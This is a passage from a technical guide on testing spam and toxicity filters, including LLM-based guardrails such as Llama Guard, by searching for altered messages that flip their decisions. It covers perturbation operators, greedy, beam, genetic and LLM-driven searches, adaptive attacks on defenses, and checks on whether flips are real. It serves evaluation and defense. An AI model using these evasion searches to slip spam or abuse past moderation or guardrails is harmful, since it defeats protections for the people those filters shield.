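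*NoisyHate* draws its perturbations more directly from real use. Ye and colleagues used a classifier to find the word in each comment that most affected its toxicity score, then replaced it with a spelling that people had used on social media. Crowd workers checked whether the replacements were plausible, which left 1,339 comments. People wrote the altered spellings, but a program inserted them into the comments.

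Perspective recognized 81.4% of the original comments as toxic and 67.2% of the altered ones. A version of the language model RoBERTa recognized 91.5% of the originals but at most 55.7% of the altered comments, since that was the score of BERT, which came second to Perspective. RoBERTa therefore lost at least 35.8 points, while Perspective lost 14.2. Picking the model with the best score on clean text would have meant picking one that was much weaker on text as some people really write it. Every comment in the set is toxic, so these figures don't show how many acceptable comments each system would have flagged.

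Invented operators can be harsher than observed ones. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on *NoisyHate* and on a well-known set of online comments altered with nine operators of its own. The paper describes its own alterations as extreme and those in *NoisyHate* as milder, and its detector did better on *NoisyHate*. The two results are not directly comparable, because the paper's own set includes acceptable comments as well as toxic ones. But they fit the idea that invented operators are better for finding a filter's limits, and observed ones for estimating what it will miss in ordinary use.

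### Operators from a language model

A language model can rewrite a message in dozens of ways, or propose new operators after reading examples of altered text. It is the practical choice for paraphrases, which are hard to produce with a fixed rule. It can also produce variations that a designer might not have thought of, although wordings from one model may share a recognizable style that real senders don't use. A model asked to rewrite clumsy spam may also correct the spelling and soften the urgency, which makes it a different message.

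Paraphrasing with a model is also hard to repeat. The output of an instruction like "Paraphrase this message" depends on the model version, the full prompt and the sampling settings, and a vendor may withdraw the model. The evaluator should record the version, prompt and settings, and save the paraphrases so that later tests can reuse them even if nobody can generate them again.

A good operator set can draw on all three sources. For the parcel test, the evaluator might take the common alterations from customers' reports, add a few harsher ones to find where the filter fails, and use a language model for the paraphrases. The evaluator should calculate a separate flip rate for each source, because averaging them would mix an estimate of everyday failures with a deliberate worst case.

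### Retraining and held-out operators

Developers can add the variants that fool a filter to its training data. Wang and colleagues did this with a BERT model trained to detect abuse. They collected 300 altered messages that had fooled the model, labeled them as toxic and retrained it. The error rate when characters were replaced with visually similar ones fell from 71.3% to 0.0%. After retraining, the highest error rate for any operator was 5.9%, for switching words into another language, down from 76.2%. Accuracy on unaltered messages fell slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

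This may not be a general solution, because the second test used the same operators as the training and a list of only 20 words for each dataset. Some of the operators also always make the same replacement for a given word. The model may have learned to recognize the altered forms of the listed words without getting better at reading altered text in general.

Retraining can also do more harm than it did for Wang and colleagues. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), adding altered text to the training data reduced accuracy on one set of unaltered comments by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. On another dataset, the same method raised their accuracy on altered text by 45.3 and 58.9 points. When Salman and colleagues retrained their own BERT spam filter, overall accuracy fell only from 99.33% to 98.93%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82%, so the filter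 would have marked nearly three times as many legitimate messages as spam.

To test whether a retrained filter has learned anything general, the evaluator needs held-out operators, which the developers did not use in training. Salman and colleagues retrained a fresh copy of the filter on two operators, inserted letters and invisible characters, and tested it on seven others. They compared it with the version trained on every operator. The table gives the share of altered spam that each version caught under three of the held-out operators.

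| Held-out operator | Before retraining | Trained on two operators | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over almost completely to operators of the same family and much less to those that work differently. In the homoglyph row, a filter trained on homoglyphs catches nearly all the spam, while one that hasn't trained on them misses a fifth. The evidence for transfer within a family is weaker than it looks, because the filter already caught more than 94% of the spam under each of the ordinary character and word operators before any retraining, which left little room for improvement. Training on the two operators closed about two thirds of the gap for homoglyphs but only half for inserted spaces.

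Kang and colleagues found much less transfer. They trained a separate detector on each of their nine operators and tested it on the other eight. Performance dropped for almost every combination, often to the level of guessing, even though several of the operators were simple character changes. Their operators altered the text more heavily than those in the spam study, which changed only one character in a word, and this may explain the difference. The heavier alterations may also have left less unaltered text for a filter to use.

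Holding out a slightly different letter swap is therefore a weak test. It is better to hold out an entire class of operators, such as paraphrases or added context, without telling the developers which one. The evaluator should also run a new search against the retrained filter, since reusing the old variants shows only whether the developers have fixed the failures they already knew about. Like new starting messages, an operator no longer counts as held out once the developers have seen the results and trained on them.

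### One test, six operators

*ACTS*, the cipher-identification benchmark, shows how much the choice of operators can change a result. It has 700 files, 100 from each of seven encryption methods. One classifier it tests is a fixed rule based only on file size. For instance, the rule predicts the AES family of ciphers if the size is a multiple of 16 bytes, and the DES family if it is a multiple of 8 but not of 16. *ACTS* labels this rule an "LLM heuristic" because it imitates guesses that language models had made, but this test did not use a language model.

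The other three classifiers learned from statistical features of the files. The most accurate was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It identified 61.6% of the files correctly. The size rule identified between 44.4% and 51.4%, depending on how it broke ties.

| Operator | Size rule | Random forest | Logistic regression | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 random byte | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
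| Change 10 random bytes | 0.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Add 16 zero bytes at the start | 0.0% | 76.1% | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Add 16 zero bytes at the end | 0.0% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 43.6% |
| Invert the last 16 bytes | 0.0% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Change the file size | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A test with only the first five operators would make the size rule look flawless and the random forest fragile. *ACTS* calls the size rule "robustly wrong" because the rule ignores the bytes.

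The zeros at the start and end do change the size of the file. The rule's prediction stays the same only because the operator adds 16 bytes, and a multiple of 16 plus 16 is still a multiple of 16. If the operator had added 8 bytes, the rule as *ACTS* states it would have switched its AES predictions to DES and its DES predictions to AES. Its perfect score on those two rows therefore depends on a strength setting that happened to be a multiple of 16.

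The benchmark's method description defines the first five operators but not the sixth, "file-size manipulation", in the last row. This could mean adding 8 bytes or cutting the file in half. If a change destroys part of the evidence for the right answer, a different classification may not indicate a flaw in the classifier.

With the same files and classifier, the random forest's average flip rate is 6.1% for the three operators that change existing bytes, 33.2% when the two that insert zeros are added, and 44.3% when the change in file size is also included. Because the average depends on which operators are included, none of these figures can be treated as the random forest's robustness.

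The ranking of two filters can depend on which operators are used. In Kang and colleagues' study, Perspective averaged 64.6% accuracy on the seven character and word operators, and OpenAI's moderation service averaged 56.7%. On the two operators that added surrounding text, Perspective averaged 65.4% and OpenAI's service 82.8%. If the evaluator reports a separate rate for each operator, a customer who expects misspellings and one who expects padded messages could reasonably choose different filters.

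## Running the search

After choosing the operators, the evaluator needs a procedure for deciding which variants to send to the filter, because even a short message can have more variants than anyone could test. If each of $W$ words has $T$ possible replacements, every word can take $T+1$ forms, counting the original, and the number of variants is

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

A 20-word message with five possible changes to each word has about 3.7 quadrillion variants, counting those that leave some words unchanged. A search might try a few hundred of them, and the same filter can look robust or fragile depending on which ones it tries.

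### A message with 79 variants

The toy message "Claim your free parcel prize today" is short enough that a reader can work out every answer by hand. For this section, the toy filter also scores four synonyms. A second operator swaps two letters at a fixed position in a word, which reduces that word's score to 0.

| Word | Score | Synonym | Synonym's score | Score after a letter swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
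| Claim | 2 | Collect | 1 | 0 |
| your | 0 | none | – | 0 |
| free | 2 | complimentary | 1 | 0 |
| parcel | 1 | package | 1 | 0 |
| prize | 3 | gift | 2 | 0 |
| today | 0 | none | – | 0 |

The filter still blocks at 5 or more. A variant may contain any number of synonyms but only one letter swap, and no word may change twice.

Synonyms alone give 15 variants, none of which pass. Even "Collect your complimentary package gift today" scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. Allowing a letter swap as well gives 79 variants, of which 11 pass. Six of the 11 have the swap in "prize", the word with the highest score.

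### Exhaustive search and random sampling

Exhaustive search tests every variant.

```
for v in all_variants(message):
    if passes(v): return v
return "no variant passes"
```

Exhaustive search needs only the filter's decisions, not its scores, and it is the only method in this section that can prove that no variant changes the decision. For example, testing all 15 synonym variants shows that these synonyms cannot get the toy message through. If the search tests variants with fewer changes first, it also finds the smallest change that works. With both operators, none of the ten single changes passes, but 2 of the 26 variants with two changes do, so the search needs at most 36 queries to find one, including the query for the original.

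For longer messages, the budget runs out when the search has covered only the start of its list. If the search works through the combinations from the last word backwards, its first thousand variants of the 20-word message all leave the first 16 words unchanged.

Random sampling avoids this bias by drawing from the whole set.

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    v = random choice from all_variants(message)
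    if passes(v): return v
return "none found"
```

It also needs only decisions. If a share $s$ of the variants flips, the chance of finding at least one flip in $n$ draws with replacement is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

and the average number of draws needed is $1/s$. For the toy message this is 79/11, or about 7. Random sampling has no dead ends, but it makes no use of earlier results, so the hundredth draw is no more likely to succeed than the first.

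### Greedy search

Greedy search uses the filter's scores. In its plain form, it tests each possible change on its own, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats from there. On the toy message, it tests four synonyms and six letter swaps. The swap in "prize" lowers the score most, from 8 to 5, but the filter still blocks the message. The search keeps that swap and adds a synonym, producing "Collect your free parcel pirze today", which scores 4 and passes. If the search stops at the first message that passes, it takes 12 queries, including one for the original message.

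Testing every remaining option in every round takes many queries to the filter when the message is long. A version that needs fewer queries ranks the words by importance and then goes through them once.

```
for word in message:
    importance[word] = score(message) - score(message without word)
current = message
for word in message, most important first:
    candidates = current with each option for word
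    for v in candidates:
        if passes(v): return v
    current = lowest-scoring of current and candidates
return "none found"
```

The first loop deletes words only to rank them. The operator set doesn't include deleting words, so a message with a missing word cannot count as a flip even if it passes the filter. For the toy message, six deletions rank "prize" first, with "claim" and "free" tied for second. The search then tries "gift" and the letter swap for "prize", keeps the swap, and finds the flip with "collect". It uses 10 queries in total.

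Both versions need scores, because the filter returns "block" for all ten single changes to the toy message. A decision-only search can instead start from a heavily altered variant that passes and undo its changes one at a time. Suppose random sampling has found "Collect your complimentary package pirze today", which scores 3. Restoring "parcel" and then "free" raises the score to 4, and the message still passes. Restoring either "claim" or "prize" as well would make the filter block it, so after four queries the search has reduced the four changes to two.

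A greedy search that uses scores can still get stuck on a plateau, where no single change affects the score. For example, a filter might add three points if a message contains "prize", "gift" or both. In a message that contains both, deleting either word leaves the score unchanged, so both words rank last, even though replacing both would remove all three points.

*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) reports such plateaus in programs that infer a rule from a few examples. In the tests where an attack required two changes, exhaustive search found it but greedy search missed it, because the first change could appear harmless until the second was made. The paper therefore calls a failed greedy attack "weak evidence".

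### Beam search and genetic search

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the $b$ best variants after each round instead of only one. With $b = 1$, it is the same as greedy search.

```
kept = [message]
while kept is not empty:
    candidates = every single change to every message in kept
    for v in candidates:
        if passes(v): return v
    kept = the b lowest-scoring candidates
return "none found"
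```

A modified toy example shows the difference between greedy search and beam search. Suppose the threshold is 4, the synonym for "prize" is "reward" with a score of 0.5, and a variant may contain at most one synonym and one swap. Greedy search again starts with the swap in "prize", which lowers the total to 5. The best synonym then lowers it to 4, which the filter still blocks, and no more changes are allowed. Beam search with a width of two also keeps the "reward" version, which scores 5.5. Swapping letters in "claim" lowers that score to 3.5, so the variant passes.

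In the programming study, a beam of 32 matched exhaustive search on every case measured. But a beam can fill up with near-copies of one variant and then perform little better than greedy search, and it can also fail on a long enough plateau. Beam search can also help with quality. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) keeps searching after the first flip until it has found a set number of flips, then selects the one closest in meaning to the original text.

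Genetic search keeps a population of variants and combines them.

```
population = p copies of message, each with one random word changed
repeat g times:
    score every member of population
    if any member passes: return it
    draw pairs of parents, favoring low scores
    children = mix each pair's words, then change one random word
    population = best member + children
return "none found"
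```

In the original toy example, one parent might have the swap in "prize" and another might have "collect". Neither passes, but a child that inherits both changes scores 4. Mixing can also produce a child with two letter swaps, which the rules forbid, so the program must check each child against the limits. Genetic search needs scores to choose parents. It tends to get stuck when the whole population descends from one early success, and runs with different random seeds may give different results.

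### How the cost grows with length

The table gives the most queries each search can need, excluding the one for the original message. These limits are based on five options per word, one change per word, a beam width of 8, and a genetic search with a population of 60 and 20 rounds. Random sampling has no row because the evaluator sets its number of queries.

| Method | Maximum queries | 20 words | 200 words |
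|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | $(T+1)^W - 1$ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵⁵ |
| Greedy with word ranking | $W + WT$ | 120 | 1,200 |
| Plain greedy | $TW(W+1)/2$ | 1,050 | 100,500 |
| Beam | $TW + bTW(W-1)/2$ | 7,700 | 797,000 |
| Genetic | about $gpT$ | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Most successful searches stop well short of these limits. Still, when a message is ten times longer, word ranking needs ten times as many queries, and plain greedy or beam search needs about a hundred times as many. Genetic search needs the same number but explores a smaller share of the space.

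### Yoo and colleagues' comparison

By 2020, researchers had published many search methods for altering text, often with a new operator or a looser meaning check in the same paper. A higher success rate could therefore come from a better search or from these other changes. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) held the operators and meaning checks constant and changed only the search. It tested two kinds of language model, BERT and the older LSTM, on Yelp reviews, film reviews, and pairs of sentences in which one may or may not follow from the other.

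The comparison was repeated with three sources of replacement words. GloVe represents words as vectors, and the replacements are a word's near neighbors. HowNet groups words by components of meaning, and WordNet is a dictionary-like database. Every replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word and pass a strict similarity check. The table shows success rates against BERT on the Yelp reviews.

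| Search | GloVe | HowNet | WordNet | Average queries, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 91.9% | 54.3% | 238 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 93.2% | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam of 8 | 42.7% | 95.6% | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 89.3% | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 96.6% | 74.9% | 28,971 |

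Particle swarm search resembles genetic search, except that each member also moves towards the best variants that it and the whole group have found. It had the highest success rate here but needed about three times as many queries as beam search in the WordNet test. Yoo and colleagues recommend word ranking when texts are long or time is limited, and beam or particle swarm search otherwise. Genetic search beat the wider beam in only one of their 15 combinations of model, dataset and word source.

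The source of replacements affected the success rate more than the search method did. Switching from GloVe to HowNet raised the success rate of beam search from 42.7% to 95.6%, and no change of search method with the same source made as large a difference. Ranking the words added almost 20 points with HowNet but less than half a point with WordNet. A result showing that one search method beats another may therefore not hold after the evaluator changes the operators.

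The query averages cover only successful attacks. Failed searches often run until they have no options left, so the average over all messages tested was probably higher than the table suggests. The search in the random-order row still uses scores to choose the best replacement for each word, so it is not random sampling.

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) questioned whether such tests were suitable for comparing search methods. Simple heuristics that picked similar words without querying the model often succeeded under the constraints, and nearly always succeeded without them, using about a tenth of the queries. Berger and colleagues concluded that the benchmark tasks were too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods.

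### More recent comparisons

Word ranking uses one query per word before it changes anything. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) looked for ways to use fewer queries in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*. An earlier method deletes each half of the text in turn, continues with the half whose deletion lowers the score more, and repeats until one word is left. It can find a word in a 200-word review with about 16 queries instead of 200. But it must repeat the search for each additional word, and in a test on film reviews it used more queries in total than greedy selection, 484 against 425.

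Belde and colleagues' hybrid starts with whole sentences, narrows down to smaller pieces, and tests single words only near the end. It needed 362 queries in the same test and succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% for greedy selection. The paper's example of its headline saving, from 484 queries to 362, compares the hybrid with the halving method. The hybrid used 15% fewer queries than greedy selection. On short news items, the sentence version used slightly more queries than greedy selection, so an evaluator testing text messages would gain little from it.

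In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight text-editing methods against Jev, a model that chooses among options supplied with each request. One task was to detect spam in text messages. The table shows four of the methods. A checked flip is one where two other language models, working separately, still gave the right answer for the altered message.

| Method | Changes | Flips, unchecked | Flips, checked | Average queries, four tasks |
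|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 14.4% | 3.1% | 115 |
| TextFooler | Words | 11.3% | 2.1% | 329 |
| SememePSO | Words | 23.7% | 8.2% | 2,027 |
| Charmer | Characters | 83.5% | 50.5% | 5,756 |

An evaluator using only DeepWordBug would have reported that about 3% of spam-detection decisions were vulnerable, while Charmer flipped half of those decisions. Both methods alter characters, but they apply different edits, and Lan and colleagues did not give them equal query budgets, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the search alone. Charmer used 50 times as many queries on average. Combining all eight methods raised the checked rate to 54.6%, so the other methods found a few failures that Charmer missed.

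### Loops that use a language model

All these searches choose from a fixed set of changes, whereas a language model can propose wordings outside that set. Typically, the evaluator's program asks the model for several rewrites of a message, discards those that fail the meaning check, and queries the filter with the rest. It then includes the results in the next request so that the model can build on the rewrites that came closest to changing the filter's decision. The number of queries is at most the number of rewrites per round times the number of rounds, regardless of message length.

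The loop can use the filter's scores or only its decisions, though decisions alone give the model little to build on until a rewrite first changes the decision. The loop gets stuck if the model keeps producing small variations on one early success. The meaning can also drift if each rewrite starts from the previous one, because ten small shifts may add up to a different message. The program should therefore compare every rewrite with the original message, not the previous one.

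It is unclear how much the feedback improves on asking for many independent rewrites. The closest recent evidence comes from a related problem, using language models to search for better computer programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate pipelines with two simple methods in four domains. One method sampled programs independently, and the other showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully. With equal budgets, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the pipeline in every setting. Because one of them also used earlier results, this is evidence against elaborate pipelines but not against feedback itself.

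*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) provides contrary evidence from a search for programs that manage a mobile network. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting the model without feedback gained little after the first few proposals, while the versions that used feedback kept improving.

The amount of searching may explain some of the disagreement. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three strategies on five tasks, varying both the number of separate starts and the number of rounds after each start. The ranking changed with the amount of searching. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single start was the best with forty.

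Counting proposals can also hide differences in token use, because a request that contains earlier results is longer than one that simply asks for a rewrite. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for comparing strategies against independent sampling at equal token counts. In that study, rerunning the candidate programs as a check eliminated a headline fivefold improvement and the ranking it had created on that task. A loop that receives scores can learn to exploit errors in the scoring.

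### The random baseline

Any guided search, with or without a language model, should have a random-sampling baseline that uses the same operators, meaning check and budget. Suppose a guided search finds flips for 30% of messages. If random sampling finds them for 28%, the guidance has added almost nothing, and a sender with no access to scores could do nearly as well. If random sampling finds them for 3%, the failures are real but rare, and finding them takes directed effort.

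Random sampling also estimates what share of all variants flip. A guided search cannot estimate this directly because it concentrates on variants that are likely to flip.

Random sampling, the baseline, is hard to beat in small search spaces. On the toy message, it needs about eight queries on average, including the one for the original message, while plain greedy search needs 12. Greedy search is more predictable because it always finds the flip on its 12th query, whereas random sampling fails to find one within 12 queries about 19% of the time.

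Random sampling loses its advantage as the space grows. If the toy message had 94 more words that the filter ignores, each open to a letter swap, there would be 1,583 variants, but still only 11 would pass. Random sampling would then need 144 draws on average, while plain greedy search would need 106 queries. The gap grows much larger when a flip requires several specific changes at once. If each word has five possible replacements, three specific replacements occur together in one of every 216 random variants, and six in one of every 46,656. A greedy search of a 20-word message could find all six in about 525 queries, if each correct replacement lowers the score more than the alternatives do.

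Random testing almost never finds very rare failures. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out, a million random tries have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion tries.

The evaluator also has to decide how to sample variants at random. If every variant of the 20-word message is equally likely, the average draw changes about 17 words, and most draws will probably fail the meaning check. Choosing the number of changes first, and then the words, gives small alterations a larger share of the budget.

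### Signs of a failed search

When a search finds few flips, either the filter is robust or the search is bad. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends several checks to tell which is the case. It was written for image classifiers, but most of its advice also applies to text.

| Result | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Random sampling finds flips that the guided search misses | The scores mislead the search, or its code has a bug |
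| Allowing more changes does not raise the flip rate | The search never uses the extra changes, or the meaning check rejects them |
| The curve of flips against queries is flat from the start | The search gets no useful feedback, or its changes do not reach the filter |
| The curve is still rising when the budget runs out | The search stopped too early |

The first comparison needs a large budget and should be made message by message. It is a warning sign if random sampling eventually flips messages that the guided search failed to flip. A difference in speed is not, since random sampling is often faster than greedy search on the toy message even though both work. Comparing only average rates can miss the problem, because two searches that each flip 20% of messages may flip different ones. For images, the guidelines suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred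 inputs, which may be too expensive if the filter charges for every query.

Loosening the limits should never make a search less successful, because every variant allowed under the old limits is still available. A search with no limits should succeed on every message, since it can turn the spam into a genuine delivery notice if nothing else works. Such a variant doesn't count as a failure of the filter, but if the search can't produce one, something is wrong with the search.

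A flat curve may mean that the program is submitting the original message each time, or that a preprocessing step is removing every change before the message reaches the filter. It can also be correct, as it is for the toy message when only synonyms are allowed. To find out, the evaluator can run the same code on a filter with a known weakness, such as the toy filter with both operators, where a working search should find one of the 11 passing variants. For short messages, exhaustive search can also give the right answer for the real filter.

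Some of these checks can run automatically. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) developed six indicators that detect failures in gradient-based searches, which use a model's internals to calculate which changes will affect its output most. They applied the indicators to more than 15 models and found them useful for correcting earlier evaluations. A search can also fail because the program that runs it is flawed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a standard procedure for comparing how well different implementations of an attack expose a model's weaknesses. An evaluator who downloads a well-known search should therefore test that implementation before relying on it.

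### Adapting the search to the defense

A search that works on one filter may fail on another simply because it was designed for the first. Suppose the toy filter's developers add a spelling corrector that changes "pirze" back to "prize". The recorded flip, "Collect your free parcel pirze today", now scores 7, and the filter blocks it.

But if the corrector also changes "calim", a misspelling of "claim", to "calm", which scores 0, a new greedy search would keep the misspelling because it still lowers the score, then add two synonyms. After 16 queries in total, it would reach "Calim your complimentary parcel gift today", which scores 4 after correction and passes, so the defense would have removed the failure that the old search found but not this one.

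Running the search again is the minimum. An evaluator who knows about the corrector can also test directly which misspellings it gets wrong and try those first. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* considers this kind of adaptation the most important part of testing a defense, because existing attacks were tuned to earlier defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) follows the same principle, looking for possible weaknesses in each defense's paper and then building an attack around them. It claims that robustness claims need a strong adaptive test, not that the underlying techniques are worthless.

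Lan and colleagues' spam results show how reusing variants built against one model to test others could be misleading. When the models answered by choosing a label, variants built to fool Jev produced checked flips on 64.6% of the messages that Jev had classified correctly. The same variants produced checked flips on only 10.2% to 43.9% for five other models. Those models may be more robust than Jev, but these figures can't establish that because the searches used only Jev's scores.

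When a defense involves chance, such as a filter that randomly changes its preprocessing for each query, a search may keep a useless edit because of one lucky score. Averaging each variant's score over several queries gives the search more reliable feedback but increases the total number of queries. The evaluator can also temporarily hold the random choice constant. If the search still fails, randomness isn't the cause, and the search itself may be broken.

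*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have defeated more than 50 defenses published at leading machine-learning venues. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that defenses typically perform worse when the attacker can query them and adapt. According to the 2025 paper, outsiders are unlikely to re-test defenses for large language models as thoroughly as they did earlier ones, because the models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient. If so, a filter may have no published successful attacks only because nobody has run a thorough search.

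## Re-checking the flips

A flip recorded by the search may not be a real failure of the filter. The variant may have passed by chance, because some filters return different results for the same text. The vendor may have updated the filter between the queries for the original and the variant. Or the variant's meaning may have changed enough that it should no longer be blocked, and the automatic meaning check missed a change that any reader would notice.

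The re-check deals with these possibilities in order, starting with the cheapest tests.

1. Resubmit the variant and its starting message several times each, alternating between the two.
2. Keep the flip only if the answers satisfy a pass rule that the evaluator wrote down before the search.
3. Remove near-duplicates among the remaining flips.
4. Undo any edits that the flip doesn't need.
5. Draw a random sample of what is left, and have people label it without seeing the filter's decisions.
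6. Reduce the flip rate by the share of flips that they reject.

### Flips that happen by chance

Take a filter that passes an unaltered spam message 1% of the time, at random. If someone submits the same message 50 times, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 0.395$$

A search with a budget of 50 queries would therefore report flips for 39.5% of the messages even if its operators changed nothing. In a test with 300 starting messages, that is about 118 apparent failures. (The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at jailbreaking a chatbot, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out.)

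The remedy is a no-change control, in which the evaluator runs the search program with the operators switched off. The program repeatedly submits the unaltered message, with the same budget and the same rule for stopping at a flip. If the search flips 45% of the messages and the control flips 39.5%, the alterations have had very little effect. Running the control on all 300 messages could double the number of submissions, but a random subset of 100 is often enough to show whether chance is a serious problem.

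The control is necessary because its result can't be calculated from the filter's average inconsistency. An average of 1% can arise in different ways. If every message passes 1% of the time, 39.5% of messages flip at least once in 50 queries. If 2% of the messages are borderline and pass half the time, while the rest never pass, the average is still 1%, but only 2% of messages ever flip.

The control can also miss randomness that affects only the variant's result. For example, a version of the toy filter might randomly add or subtract 1 before comparing the score with the threshold of 5. "Claim your free parcel prize today" scores 8, which becomes 7 or 9, so the filter always blocks it and the control finds no flips. "Claim your free parcel pirze today" scores 5, which becomes 4 or 6, so the filter passes it half the time. The misspelling has exposed a real weakness, but a sender couldn't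 rely on it. To find out how reliable a flip is, the evaluator has to resubmit the variant itself.

### Choosing a pass rule

Inconsistent answers are a particular problem with filters built on language models, which may choose their output partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, a study of jailbreaking, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the effect. They ran four automated attacks on five chatbot models and used two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model, to judge whether each attack had succeeded. Llama Guard is itself a content filter, so the study also shows how consistently such a filter answers.

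Attack success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with a single judgment per attack than when all ten repeated judgments had to agree. Under the stricter rule, one attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, the drop disappeared, so the judge's randomness must have caused it. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because the paper mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

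A temperature of 0 doesn't always make a model consistent. Monteuuis and colleagues also put 20 harmless questions to two commercial models, ten times each, at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time. A filter will probably vary less, since it has to repeat only a one-word decision rather than a whole paragraph. An evaluator who can change the temperature should set it to 0 only if customers will use the filter that way.

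The pass rule sets how many of the repeated submissions must pass. The table shows how likely a variant is to meet each of three possible rules, depending on how often the filter actually passes it.

| How often the filter passes the variant | 5 of 5 must pass | At least 4 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| 90% | 59% | 92% | 99% |

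All three rules eliminate flukes, but they differ in how they treat variants that pass often, though not always. The right choice depends on the claim. Monteuuis and colleagues count only attacks that succeed every time, which suits a claim about reliable failures. With ten repeats, though, their rule would reject about two out of three variants that each pass 90% of the time. A spammer who sends the same text to 10,000 people would still reach about 5,000 of them with a variant that passes half the time. An evaluator concerned with such senders could choose a looser rule and also report the average share of resubmissions that passed.

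The query that first produced the flip must not count towards the rule. The search kept that variant because it passed, so counting that result would make a chance pass more likely to be confirmed as a flip.

Applying the rule during the search is better still. If the search stops at a fluke, it may miss a real flip a few queries later. Monteuuis and colleagues had the attack program accept a candidate only after ten consistent successes, and the share of attacks that survived ten further judgments rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Confirming flips immediately needn't add many queries, since the program repeats only those that appear to have worked.

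Re-checking a flip also involves resubmitting the original message. If the original now passes too, either the message is borderline or the filter has changed, and the recorded flip is not evidence that the alteration worked. Alternating between the original and the altered message ensures that both are tested on the same version of the filter. If the toy filter's developers have added their spelling corrector since the search, a flip that relied on "pirze" will disappear. That flip is still a finding about the old version, but it shouldn't count for or against the new one. If the service returns scores, comparing the original's current score with its recorded one may reveal an update even if the decision hasn't changed.

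Repeated submissions are only informative if the filter processes each one afresh. A service that returns stored answers will look perfectly consistent even if the filter is not. The evaluator can ask the vendor whether the service stores answers, or spread the repeats over several days, though the vendor may update the filter in the meantime.

### Near-duplicates and unnecessary edits

A search that continues after its first flip can produce dozens of variants that exploit the same weakness. "Collect your free parcel pirze today" and "Collect your free package pirze today" both pass because of the same two changes. Reviewing both adds little, and if such pairs fill the sample, 30 judgments may be only as informative as ten independent ones. For an any-flip rate, the evaluator can keep one variant per starting message, since each message counts once. For a per-variant rate, removing duplicates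 from the flips but not from the variants that stayed blocked would make the filter look better than it is.

The second of those variants also has an unnecessary edit, because the filter gives "parcel" and "package" the same score. To find such edits, the evaluator can restore the original words one at a time, as a decision-only search does. If the filter is inconsistent, each step needs more than one query, and the final text has to satisfy the pass rule again because it is a new variant.

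Cleaning up the variants before people read them can keep a valid finding from being rejected. A search might make three edits to "Pay £2 to release your parcel". Two get the message past the filter, but the third turns the demand into a piece of information. Reviewers would rightly reject this variant, but they might accept it with the third edit undone. Cleaning up can also create new duplicates, so the evaluator should check for them again before drawing the sample.

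### How earlier flips fared with human readers

Researchers who showed recorded flips to people have repeatedly found that many were invalid. Morris and colleagues used surveys of human readers to design the stricter meaning checks that removed most of a synonym attack's apparent successes. For each combination of attack and dataset, they asked ten people about each of 100 successful variants. Readers saw the original and the variant side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

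Morris and colleagues had proposed a minimum average score of 4 for a valid variant. Both attacks fell short, averaging 3.28 and 2.70. In one example, a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which seems reasonable.

They also learned that the wording of the question matters. People tend to rate two sentences as "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, which makes attacks that change only a word or two look more successful than they are. Asking explicitly whether the changes preserve the meaning avoids some of this. Even then, on average only about five of the ten readers chose the same point on the scale, so a single reader's rating would have been unreliable.

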